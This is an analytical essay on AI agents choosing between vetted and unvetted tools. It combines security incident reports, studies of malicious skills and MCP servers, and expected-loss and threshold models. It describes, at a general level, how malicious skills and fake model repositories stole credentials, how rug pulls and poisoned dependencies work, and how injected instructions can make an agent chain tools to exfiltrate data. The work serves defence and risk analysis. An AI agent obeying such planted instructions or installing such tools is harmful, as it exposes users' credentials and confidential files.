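# Should AI Agents Prefer Vetted but Weaker Tools over Better-Fitting Unvetted Ones?

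## What is an agent choosing between when it picks a tool?

AI agents are systems built on language models that take actions to complete a task, such as searching the web, running programs or sending messages. They do most of this through tools, which can be anything outside the model that the agent can call or install, such as a function, a software package, a remote service or another agent. Agents increasingly look for tools themselves while they work, and the tool that fits the task best may come from a maker nobody has checked. Someone then has to decide, either at that moment or through a rule set in advance, whether the agent should use a weaker tool because a known party has vetted it.

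An agent might look for a tool like Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI released in April 2026 that detects and redacts personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). By 7 May a fake version, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, was trending on Hugging Face, a public site where people share AI models. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the fake, gives the fullest account in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The uploader had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation, and had added an instruction to download the files and run a start-up script.

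The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. It then called a function, named to suggest a routine integrity check, that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command ultimately ran a program that collected browser passwords, cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots and sent them away. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged those numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two machine-made patterns. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

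Accounts differ on whether the fake could redact anything. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *SINGED*, a test of agents inspired by the incident, that the fake copied the original's functionality as well as its description. HiddenLayer's advisory, which is closer to the incident, describes only decoy code. HiddenLayer wrote for people who had downloaded the files and reported no agents among the victims. Still, an agent looking for a redaction tool that week would have seen the same page, with the right name, a professional description and a very large download count.

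### Tools, skills, servers and registries

Many agents get tools through one of two open standards. The older is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting ten applications to fifty tools could take five hundred pieces of custom software, one for each pair. With MCP, each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, which takes sixty pieces of work. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, and it may run on the user's machine or its developer's.

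The newer standard covers skills, which are folders of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to learn how to do a kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have adopted it and that community marketplaces hold hundreds of thousands of skills. Part of the appeal is that writing a skill takes no programming, since the only required file is a page of ordinary prose with a name and a description at the top.

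Agents and their users find tools in registries, which are public or private catalogues. Some registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, store the software itself. The official MCP Registry stores only descriptions of servers and the locations of their software.

Neither standard requires review, but an earlier system did. From 2023 to 2024, OpenAI ran a store of ChatGPT plugins, each of which had to pass automated and human checks before publication. Plugin code ran on the provider's servers, never on the user's machine. Few developers or users adopted the store, and OpenAI shut it down in April 2024. The shutdown also removed checks that had settled part of the question before any user or model had to choose a tool.

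### One choice, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to redact two hundred scanned letters. The agent has no tool for the job, so it turns the task into a query and sends it to a registry or a search engine. Some registries match on meaning as well as keywords. Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes*, for example, list a "semantic search" for skills. The agent can see its query and the results, but not what the index left out.

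A tool search returns a ranked list of candidates, with names, short descriptions and perhaps download counts or ratings. The tools' makers wrote the names and descriptions, and someone can fake the download counts, as the Hugging Face case showed. Two MCP servers can have the same name, and the protocol's rules advise developers not to rely on names to tell servers apart. The agent usually cannot tell why one candidate ranks above the next.

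The model then selects a tool based on its definition. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, a definition holds a name, a description and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. It may also hold a schema of the outputs and "annotations", which are the maker's statements about behaviour, for instance that the tool only reads data. Software that connects to a server must treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained on the project's blog that a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. No standard field records whether an outside party has checked the tool. For skills, the model judges relevance at this stage from the name and description alone. So the agent estimates task fit, meaning how well the tool would do the job if it behaved honestly, largely from text that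 the maker wrote to attract users.

If the tool runs locally, the agent next installs it on the user's machine, where it often runs with the user's own permissions. If the source is open, the agent can read it first, which helps up to a point. A careful reader of the fake Privacy Filter's script would have found a suspicious download. But the password-stealing program itself was not in the repository, so the attacker could replace it at any time without changing a file there. If the tool runs on a remote server, the agent gets only an address and has no code to read.

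Model Context Protocol (2025) required the applications that host agents to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. But the project's blog acknowledged in March 2026 that most applications treat installation as the sign of trust and draw no finer distinctions afterwards. Li and colleagues point out that approving a skill once covers every later session and action. The approval is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version, so it also covers any changes someone later makes to the contents.

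Then the agent calls the tool. For a redaction tool, the input is the confidential letter itself. The agent knows what it handed over, but it cannot see where the letter goes next unless other software is recording the tool's network traffic.

The tool returns a redacted letter, which the agent can check for missed names. The agent can't tell from the letter whether the tool also kept a copy, since a tool that keeps one can return the same text as a tool that doesn't. Skills make this harder to detect because when a skill directs the agent to run a bundled script, only the script's output enters the model's working text, not its code.

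A good first result is also weak evidence that a tool will keep working well. MCP servers can notify connected applications when their list of tools changes, but these notifications don't cover a maker rewriting a tool's code while leaving its definition unchanged. Security engineers use the term "rug pull" for a quiet change in the behaviour of a tool that people already rely on.

### What "trusted" can mean

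People call a tool trusted when they have answered any one of four questions about it. The fake Privacy Filter shows how much the answers can differ.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | The fake Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it? | A signature, or a verified account or web domain | An account named Open-OSS, not OpenAI |
| Is the file unaltered since its maker released it? | A cryptographic fingerprint of the file | Probably yes: users received what the uploader had posted |
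| Does it behave as described? | Code review, or test runs under observation | No |
| Is it any good at the task? | Trials on sample documents | HiddenLayer found only decoy code |

The first two questions concern provenance, the evidence of who made a tool, how they built it and how it reached the agent. Good provenance doesn't guarantee a good tool. A well-known company can validly sign a redactor that misses half the names on a page, while an anonymous student may have written the best redactor available, with no malicious code in it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, a survey of agent security by Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), makes a similar distinction. It treats origin and integrity as fixed properties that an agent can verify by cryptography, and behaviour as something that needs testing and continued monitoring, because an authentic tool may degrade or turn malicious.

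A tool's privilege is what it has permission to read, change or send, whoever made it. A redactor needs to read one document and write another. It doesn't need the user's mailbox, and if it runs locally it may not need the internet. An unknown maker's redactor with no network connection has far fewer ways to leak a letter than a famous maker's redactor with access to everything. Microsoft limits privilege even for its own staff's tools. Dhamsania (2026) reports in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that the company issues short-lived access tokens with minimal permissions even for traffic inside its network, because it doesn't assume that internal traffic can be trusted.

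The software that runs the agent sets a tool's privileges, and it may ignore what the tool's maker intended. A skill's author can list the tools the skill should be able to use. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies that list, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents does not read it. The same skill can therefore run with different privileges in two products from one company. The risk also depends on the other tools in the session. A tool that searches email may be harmless alone but dangerous beside one that can post to the web, because an attacker who plants instructions in a message could get the agent to find private data with the first tool and send it out with the second.

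### Who does the vetting

A vetted tool is one that a named party has checked against stated criteria. The user could be that party, among others, and could check a tool by reading its code or trying it on harmless files. Few users will manage that for every tool an agent picks up in an afternoon. The official advice for skills is to install them only from trusted sources, but users must still work out which sources to trust.

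An employer can vet a tool once for all its staff. When the MCP Registry opened in September 2025, the Model Context Protocol project (2025) expected companies with strict security requirements to build private registries on the public data. A public marketplace can also vet tools for all its users, as OpenAI's plugin store did. Outside auditors could do so too. Wibowo and Polyzos describe catalogue designs in which an accredited body signs a claim, for example that a service complies with US health-privacy law, and the entry distinguishes it from claims the maker has merely declared. The signature shows who vouches for the claim, but the agent or its owner still has to judge whether to trust that body.

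A listing in the official MCP Registry, which Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft back, certifies much less than vetting of this kind. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a publisher must prove control of a GitHub account or a web domain, and the server's listed name then begins with that account or domain. For servers packaged as container images, a common format for shipping software, the registry also checks for a label that ties the image to the listing. These checks help an agent that already knows which domain belongs to OpenAI, but they would not have stopped a publisher called Open-OSS, who could have proved control of an account with that name.

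Beyond that, the makers supply the information themselves. The registry leaves code scanning to the sites that host the software and to downstream marketplaces. Tadas Antanavicius, one of the registry's maintainers, said during development that source-code scanning and defences against poisoned tools would wait until after the first version, according to Socket, a software security company. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work once they learn of them, but not servers that are buggy or have security holes. A listing therefore helps with the first of the four questions in the table but leaves behaviour and quality open. The documentation still describes the registry as a preview.

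### A redaction job with two tools

In a hypothetical example, a law firm's agent redacts documents one job at a time and can use either of two tools. The firm's security staff have vetted the first: they read its code, recorded its network traffic while running it on dummy files, and limited agents to a single version. Its work is worth $90 a job to the firm after fees. The second tool comes from a public registry. The firm knows nothing about its maker and has found no sign that anyone has checked it. This tool handles handwriting better, and if it does nothing malicious, its work is worth $97 a job after fees.

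The cost of a leak depends on the document. A leak of confidential client files costs the firm $50,000, while a leak of nearly public papers, such as court filings due for release within days, costs $500. The better tool is worth the same extra $7 in both cases. We still need to know how much more likely the unvetted tool is to leak, which depends partly on how many of the tools in such a registry are harmful.

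## How often are unvetted tools harmful, and how much does vetting help?

The law firm needs a base rate, the share of tools in a pool that are malicious. Nearly all the published counts cover skills, and they range from about 0.02% to about 20%. Most of that gap comes from which marketplace people examined, in which week, and what they counted as one malicious skill.

### January 2026: 157 skills in 98,380

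Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, give the best-documented low figure for how often unvetted tools are harmful. In January 2026 they copied 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, neither of which vetted its listings. They searched the skills for suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to a minute in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it did. Two reviewers independently examined the 762 that behaved most suspiciously, and both judged 157 of them malicious, or 0.16% of those copied. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

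The true share was probably higher. The reviewers checked a sample of 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. About 2% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, and 93% contained triggers that never fired during the test. Nobody knows how many of those triggers would have done harm. If the sample is typical, the missed attacks alone would raise the share to about 0.24%. If every dormant trigger also hid an attack, the share would be about 4%. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

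The count also depends heavily on one publisher, who made 85 of the 157 skills from a single template. Each of the 85 posed as a connection to a different well-known brand. Without that publisher, the confirmed share would have been 0.07%.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

A few weeks later, attackers flooded another marketplace, ClawHub, with malicious skills. ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became very popular in early 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious upload to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu. The campaign's name, ClawHavoc, comes from *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), an audit that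 the security company Koi published the next day.

The skills were disguised as tools such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and Google Workspace connectors. Many came with 500 to 700 lines of professional-looking documentation, which Antiy thinks an AI probably wrote. A section headed "Prerequisites" listed a helper program to install first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which virus scanners can't scan. Mac users got a terminal command that downloaded a program that steals passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files from the user's document folders.

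A few skills worked differently. Two that searched a prediction market contained what looked like working search code, but a line about 180 lines into it opened a back door whenever someone ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

Popularity was a poor sign of safety. Antiy found 60 malicious skills from one account still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them. Someone may have inflated that total, as with the fake Privacy Filter, so we can't infer from it how many people the skills harmed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a study from the security company Snyk (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), also reports that many malicious skills had significant download counts before their removal. OpenClaw's founder responded to the campaign by adding a report button, and the marketplace now hides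 any skill that three or more users report.

### Four counts of one marketplace

The published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub in February 2026 look irreconcilable at first.

| Who counted | As of | Malicious skills | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 listed | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 76 | 3,984 analysed | 1.9% |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | Those 1,184 plus 3,498 left after removals | About 25% |
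| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 listed | About 7.7% |

The count of 76 is low because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included only skills they had confirmed by hand, and they did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. By 2 February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) had identified 314 malicious skills from hightower6eu alone. Antiy's count of 1,184 is high because it covers ClawHub's full upload history, including skills that moderators had since removed. The 25% in the table comes from adding the removed skills back to the total.

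Copies can also inflate these counts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted a skill once however many versions it had, but counted it again if someone republished it under another name or account. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) recovered 597 known malicious skills from ClawHub's archive and found only 100 distinct ones after removing identical copies. Many malicious skills also come from the same few accounts. Antiy traced its 1,184 packages to twelve accounts, two of which had uploaded 1,067 of them. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites and found that 81% of them came from two accounts.

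The count should include the copies when it measures the risk to an agent searching a registry, because the agent can pick any of them. But the number of active attackers is more useful for forecasting next month's risk, because the total can change by hundreds when one attacker arrives or leaves.

The figure of 20% is harder to defend. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the technology company Cisco, which in March put the campaign at over 800 skills, or roughly 20% of the registry. But 800 is 20% of about 4,000, which was ClawHub's size in early February. When Koi counted 824, the marketplace listed more than 10,700 skills. The 20% probably comes from dividing a later count by an earlier total. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same 20% for Antiy's count of 1,184, which would imply about 5,900 listings. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto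 Networks, reports a separate early estimate of about 17% from the security company Bitdefender. That estimate covers only the skills Bitdefender analysed in the first few weeks.

None of these shares measures how often an agent would have encountered malicious skills after the clean-up. On 5 February, the 60 malicious skills that Antiy listed as still available made up 1.7% of the 3,498 on the site. A campaign's share also shrinks as the site grows. By mid-2026 ClawHub listed over 64,000 skills, according to Guo and colleagues, and 1,184 uploads would be less than 2% of that.

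### Registries that check and registries that don't

Wang and colleagues offer the broadest comparison between registries. They ran their own detector on 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and human reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27% of the total. Of those 400, 262 came from three registries that claim to run security checks. The shares below divide each registry's confirmed malicious skills by all the skills collected from it, including duplicates, so they are slightly low.

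| Registry | Noted by Wang and colleagues as claiming checks | Skills collected | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Yes | 37,858 | 230 | 0.61% |
| Skills Directory | Yes | 34,092 | 25 | 0.07% |
| Skills.sh | Yes | 30,789 | 7 | 0.02% |
| SkillsLLM | | 30,734 | 25 | 0.08% |
| SkillsMP | | 11,064 | 35 | 0.32% |
| Smithery | | 10,598 | 20 | 0.19% |
| Skills.rest | | 9,643 | 58 | 0.60% |

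Across the three registries with checks, 0.26% of tools were malicious, compared with 0.22% across the other four. ClawHub dominates the checked group and accounts for its higher share. Without ClawHub, the share in the checked registries falls to 0.05%, less than a quarter of the share in the others.

I don't think either comparison shows the effect of vetting. ClawHub had just been the target of the largest known campaign, and it added scanning afterward. Wang and colleagues drew partly on its archive of past uploads, so some of the 230 may predate the scanning. The share of malicious skills left in a registry also doesn't show how many the registry blocked. A registry that blocks 900 of 1,000 malicious skills is left with 100, and so is one that receives 100 and blocks none.

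The scanning let some malicious skills through. Unit 42 followed ClawHub from February to May 2026, when VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan did most of the screening. It found an account that published two skills carrying the ClawHavoc malware on 17 May, more than three months after Koi publicly described the campaign.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, using 6,309 skills sampled in July and August. The sample excluded both the most popular skills and the unused ones. According to its documentation, skillsmp scans skills automatically when a user installs them, while ClawHub's documentation describes no mandatory review before publication. Yet the researchers found signs of malicious intent in 6.6% of the skillsmp sample and 3.6% of the ClawHub sample.

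These rates are much higher than those Wang and colleagues found, largely because they measure something looser. AI models produced the verdicts, and human review of the flagged skills was still under way. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were hacking tools openly offered as such. The ClawHub figure was 6.3% before the researchers enlarged the sample, and they sampled the two marketplaces differently. Pandey and colleagues conclude only that these rates show no visible effect of the marketplaces' policies. The policies may still have an effect that is too small or too well hidden for such a sample to show.

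More selectively curated tools appear safer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical security problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, while 13.4% of the ClawHub skills they analysed had at least one. Because this compares the most popular skills on one registry with the whole of another, it can't separate the effect of vetting from that of popularity. Popularity alone is an unreliable guide to safety. In the sample from Pandey and colleagues, ClawHub skills with more downloads tended to have fewer threats, but skillsmp skills with more stars did not.

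Phone app stores have dealt with harmful uploads for longer than ClawHub has. Antiy, which has helped design security systems for Chinese phone makers' stores, says these stores spent years adding pre-listing review, automated analysis, manual spot checks and user reports as attackers adapted. It considered ClawHub's report button necessary but far from sufficient.

### When a good check goes out of date

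Even a careful review covers only what the reviewer saw. Many skills load other people's software when they run, and a skill's maker can require a specific version of each package or accept whatever version is current. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that declared such dependencies, and 2,830 of them did not require a specific version of at least one. If an attacker takes over one of those packages, the skill can become harmful even if its maker changes nothing.

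Some skills also fetch new instructions directly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one for Moltbook, a site for AI agents, that tells the agent to check for and download updates every few hours. They found no attack in it but point out that the site's operator could use it to send malicious instructions to 1.5 million users at once.

The law firm's staff limited agents to one version of the vetted redactor. That protects the firm from this kind of change only if the staff also locked the versions of everything the redactor loads.

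### Mistakes are more common than malice

A tool can also leak a letter because its maker made a mistake. Studies find such flaws much more often than they find malware. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills, published in January 2026, in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. That figure is not a malware rate, because most of the vulnerable skills were not built to harm anyone.

The large studies of MCP servers here measure flaws rather than malice. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,121 servers, assuming their makers were honest. They checked 150 of the reported flaws by hand, from a sample of 100 servers, and could reproduce 124. Some flaws came from combinations of tools. On one server, a tool refused to run dangerous commands, but an attacker could use another tool to write a forbidden command to a file and then have the first tool run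 the file.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and reported 68 vulnerabilities. Almost 92% of them did not use OAuth, the usual standard for controlling who may connect. Neither study estimates what share of MCP servers is malicious.

A flaw does harm only if something triggers it, and often that takes an outside attacker who finds it. A malicious redactor needs no outside attacker, because it receives the letter itself. Flaws also turn up in tools from respectable makers, including vetted tools, so they count against the unvetted redactor only if it has more of them or worse ones. An unknown maker adds the most risk through malice, though a security review should reduce the risk from both malice and flaws.

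### What base rate should a buyer use?

I would use a base rate between 0.2% and 3% for a skill from a large public registry in an ordinary month. The low end comes from the skills that Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues confirmed by hand. The high end is close to the share that the models used by Pandey and colleagues judged malicious (206 of 6,309 skills), excluding those they called suspicious. For a new marketplace with open publication and a campaign under way, I would use a rate nearer 10%, based on Koi's counts.

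These rates are per listing, but an agent doesn't choose listings at random. Koi found 29 malicious skills under misspellings or variations of ClawHub's own name, so an agent searching for one of those names would have faced a far higher risk than the marketplace average. Attackers also favour some subjects. Cryptocurrency tools were the largest group in Koi's first count, and by mid-February fake PDF tools had appeared too, which are closer to the law firm's business. A count of listings also may not show how far one campaign spreads. Li and colleagues cite one in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

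A malicious tool won't necessarily leak the client's letter, either. Many of the ClawHavoc skills were built to steal passwords and wallets, although the program they installed on Macs also took documents. And if the firm's unvetted redactor is an MCP server, the range comes from data on a different kind of tool.

The largest gap in the evidence is how likely the vetted redactor is to be malicious. The chance isn't zero, and none of these studies measures it for tools that a security team has read, run and locked to one version. In tests on known cases, the detector built by Wang and colleagues caught 92 of 100 malicious skills. If the firm's review caught the same share, a vetted tool would be about a twelfth as likely to be malicious as an unvetted one from the same pool. An attacker who knew what the reviewers looked for could evade them more often.

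## When is a better fit worth the extra risk?

Suppose the unvetted redactor does the job whether or not it is malicious, as a tool that secretly keeps a copy would. By choosing it, the firm gains $7 either way and accepts an extra chance of a leak. Let L be the cost of a leak, p the chance that the unvetted tool leaks and q the chance that the vetted one does. The unvetted tool is then worth 97 − p × L on average, and the vetted tool 90 − q × L. The first is larger when

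7 > (p − q) × L

So the firm should take the unvetted tool only if the gain exceeds the added probability of harm times the loss. It breaks even when that added probability equals the gain divided by the loss, which is 7 / 50,000, or 0.014%, for confidential files and 7 / 500, or 1.4%, for nearly public papers.

The American sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from 1981–82, described the same calculation as a bet. If p is now the chance that the other party is trustworthy, G the gain if they are and L the loss if they aren't, a person should place trust when

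p / (1 − p) > L / G

In one of Coleman's examples, a Norwegian shipowner phoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, to ask for £200,000 within half an hour. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release a ship without payment. The manager arranged the money within minutes and without a contract. In return, Hambros could gain future business, which is hard to price. If that business was worth £1,000, the manager needed to be more than 99.5% sure of repayment for the loan to be worth the risk.

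Coleman later devoted a chapter of *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) to trust. In his version, the gain comes only if the other party is honest, but the firm gets its extra $7 even if the tool is malicious. The firm's net loss from a malicious tool is therefore $49,993, and putting that figure into Coleman's condition gives the same break-even probability of 0.014%. If a malicious tool also failed to redact anything, the firm would lose the $90 job as well. The break-even probability would then fall to about 1.2% for nearly public papers and barely change for confidential ones.

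People don't reliably decide this way. In *Coleman's Hypothesis on trusting behaviour and a remark on meta-studies*, Bolle and Kaehler (2006) looked at whether people trust more often when trusting has a higher average payoff. Their review of earlier experiments did not confirm this, but their own experiment, which used a wider range of payoffs, did.

### The answer at different stakes

If we assume for now that the vetted tool never leaks and every malicious redactor leaks the letter, the firm can compare its $7 gain with the expected loss at several of the published base rates.

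| Share of tools that are malicious | Expected loss, confidential file | Expected loss, nearly public paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02%, the lowest registry count | $10 | $0.10 |
| 0.16%, the January 2026 count | $80 | $0.80 |
| 3%, a high estimate for an ordinary month | $1,500 | $15 |
| 20%, the highest widely quoted figure | $10,000 | $100 |

The firm should use the vetted tool for confidential files whichever count is right, because it is the better choice in every row. For nearly public papers, the unvetted tool is better by $6.20 at 0.16%, but the vetted tool is better at 20%. The choice changes at 1.4%, which is within the plausible range for an ordinary month.

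A good record can be enough for one job but not for another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes this point about agents that hand work to other agents. It treats reputation as a public history and trust as a private threshold that depends on the task.

In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a similar trade-off into tool search. Their system scores each tool by its relevance minus λ times its risk, where the operator chooses λ. On a collection of 2,032 tools, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 cut the share of riskier tools in the top five results from 18.8% to 10.0%. Ranking quality fell from 0.558 to 0.526 on a scale from 0 to 1.

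Stricter settings miss suitable tools more often. Among tasks that needed one of the riskier tools, ranking by relevance alone put a suitable one in the top five for 66%. With the risk penalty and a strict filter, that fell to 40%. "Risk" in this study means the damage a tool could do, which is closer to privilege than to the chance of a malicious maker. The score also uses the same λ for every task, whereas the law firm needs a penalty a hundred times larger for a confidential file than for a nearly public one.

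### The vetted tool can leak too

Suppose the firm's review catches 92 of every 100 malicious tools, as Wang and colleagues' detector did in tests. If 0.16% of tools are malicious, the vetted tool has about a 0.013% chance of being malicious. The added risk of the unvetted tool falls from 0.16% to about 0.147%, and the added expected loss on a confidential file falls from $80 to about $74, which doesn't change the choice.

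The correction would be larger if attackers targeted the vetted tool because many people use it. LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets software use more than 100 language models through one format, shows how that can happen. According to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* (2026), attackers first compromised Trivy, a scanner that developers use to find security holes. In March 2026 LiteLLM's automated build process pulled in the compromised scanner, which led to the theft of passwords and access keys from LiteLLM's users. In October attackers struck LiteLLM again, using stolen GitHub credentials to publish malicious versions, according to Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

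If the vetted redactor had a 0.15% chance of leaking, using the unvetted one would add only 0.01 percentage points, or $5 of expected loss. The firm should then prefer the better-fitting, unvetted redactor even for confidential files. But the firm locks the vetted redactor to a single version, which probably keeps its risk well below 0.15%.

### From one job to a thousand

Over 1,000 confidential jobs, the better-fitting, unvetted tool brings in an extra $7,000. Suppose the firm uses that same tool for every job and only the first leak costs it anything, perhaps because all the files belong to one client, who then leaves. The expected loss is still $80, so the unvetted tool is by far the better choice. If each file belongs to a different client, every leak costs another $50,000, and the vetted tool is better because the expected loss from the unvetted one rises to $80,000.

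Most real cases fall in between, depending on how many files a malicious tool takes before the firm stops it. Each leaked file adds $80 to the expected loss, so a $7,000 gain covers 87 of them. A firm that would notice the theft within 87 jobs should use the unvetted tool, but it would need network records or a public warning to notice.

Switching to a new unvetted tool for every job doesn't lower the expected loss, but it changes how the losses are distributed. If the firm uses one tool, it has a 0.16% chance of a leak that costs $50 million, whereas with a thousand independently chosen tools it has about an 80% chance of at least one leak.

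These figures also leave out rug pulls. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (2026) describes attackers who copied AI skills and later added code to steal credentials.

### Losses that spread or last

Agents that search one registry with one ranking method will often pick the same tool. In the LiteLLM case, the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock counted more than 2,500 organisations with stolen credentials. Suppose 2,500 law firms each accept a 0.16% chance of losing $50,000. Their combined expected loss is $200,000 whether they use one tool or many, but if they all use the same tool, there is a 0.16% chance that they lose $125 million at once.

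An individual firm might ignore the difference, but an insurer can't, nor can a company whose agents all follow one selection rule. A shared breach may also raise each victim's costs, because all the victims need investigators in the same week. If that doubled the loss, the break-even probability for confidential files would halve to 0.007%. Popular vetted tools concentrate losses in the same way.

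Some losses also continue after a compromise is discovered. TechRadar reports that one researcher found some of the keys stolen through LiteLLM still working nearly five months later. The firm could replace a stolen key, but it could not make a leaked letter secret again.

An average in dollars is a good guide only if the firm can absorb a loss and carry on. If one leak would close the firm, the relevant figure is its chance of surviving every job, found by multiplying together its chances of surviving each one. If each job carries an independent risk of exactly 0.014%, the firm has about an 87% chance of surviving 1,000 jobs. It would be accepting about a 13% chance of closure in exchange for $7,000.

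The $50,000 estimate of the loss is too low. If the leak would destroy a firm worth $5 million, the loss is at least $5 million, and the break-even probability drops to 0.00014%. No count of malicious tools is precise enough to show that a tool is that safe. In such cases, a person should probably decide. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents get explicit approval before they commit to irreversible or high-value transactions.

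### Is it worth checking first?

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious tools and never flags an honest one. Out of 100,000 tools at a base rate of 0.16%, 160 are malicious. The scanner removes 144 of them and leaves 16, so about 0.016% of the tools that pass are malicious. The expected loss on a confidential file falls from $80 to about $8, still just above the $7 gain. The firm would use the vetted tool whatever the scan found, so even a free scan would not help with this job. The scanner would have to catch a little over 91% of malicious tools before a clean result could change the choice.

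Doctors have a similar problem when a test is imperfect. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out that testing is worthwhile only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, doctors should withhold treatment even after a positive result, and above the upper one, they should treat even after a negative result. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas.

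For tools, malice takes the place of disease, and avoiding the tool takes the place of treatment. With no false alarms the lower threshold is zero. With a 90% catch rate, the upper threshold is

G / (G + 0.1 × (L − G))

where G is the $7 gain. That comes to about 0.14% for confidential files and 12% for nearly public papers. A base rate of 0.16% is just too high for the scan to help with a confidential file, but well within the useful range for a nearly public one.

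False alarms shrink that range. If the scanner also rejected one in ten harmless tools, then for papers that are nearly public it would save the firm about 71 cents a job by preventing leaks and cost it about 70 cents by ruling out better-fitting tools. A check can also do harm itself, as the compromised Trivy scanner did.

The medical research gives a reason to calculate these thresholds instead of guessing them. By calculation, treating tuberculosis becomes worthwhile when the probability of disease is around 2–3%, yet most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation de Rooij and colleagues offer is that physicians give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. A security team with the same instinct would reject too many tools, because a leak through a tool it approved would feel like its own fault.

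A thorough review is a one-time cost that can pay off over many jobs. Suppose the review costs $500, the base rate is 0.16%, and each leak costs another $50,000. The firm uses the new tool if it passes the review and the vetted one otherwise.

| Malicious tools the review catches | Average gain per confidential job over the vetted tool | Jobs needed to recover $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −$1.01 | Never |
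| 92% | $0.59 | About 850 |
| 99% | $6.19 | 81 |

The quality of the review matters far more here than a modest change in its price. A firm with 200 jobs ahead should buy the 99% review and decline the 92% one, even if the 92% review costs half as much. For nearly public papers, where the firm would use the unvetted tool anyway, a 90% review saves about 71 cents a job, so it pays for itself after about 700 jobs. These figures hold only if the tool doesn't change. If each new version needs another $500 review, the firm must recover that cost before the next update.

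In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) found that checking too much can also be harmful. The study used a survival game for teams of four agents, in which an agent could pay a coin to check part of a password that a teammate had solved. An agent that offered a wrong password died, and if no agent offered a password, the game eliminated one at random as a penalty for indecision. With a consistently reliable teammate, four of the six models tested checked 60–85% less than versions of themselves without memory of earlier games. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept making almost six checks a game. It scored worst in every scenario with an unreliable teammate, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision.

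The game's design made delay dangerous, and players could sometimes infer a teammate's error when a password failed. A firm may never get such a signal that a redactor is leaking data, so a run of good results justifies fewer checks only for faults the firm could have detected.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

One objection is that the firm doesn't know p. It has counts from other registries and months, but it can't tell whether this tool resembles the average one. Coleman thought this probability is often the least known of the three quantities, and that people gather information to move their estimate away from the point where the decision could go either way.

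So the objection matters most when the break-even point falls within the plausible range, which is 0.2% to 3% in an ordinary month. That happens only with papers that are nearly public, and for those the answer depends on how the firm deals with not knowing where in the range the true figure lies.

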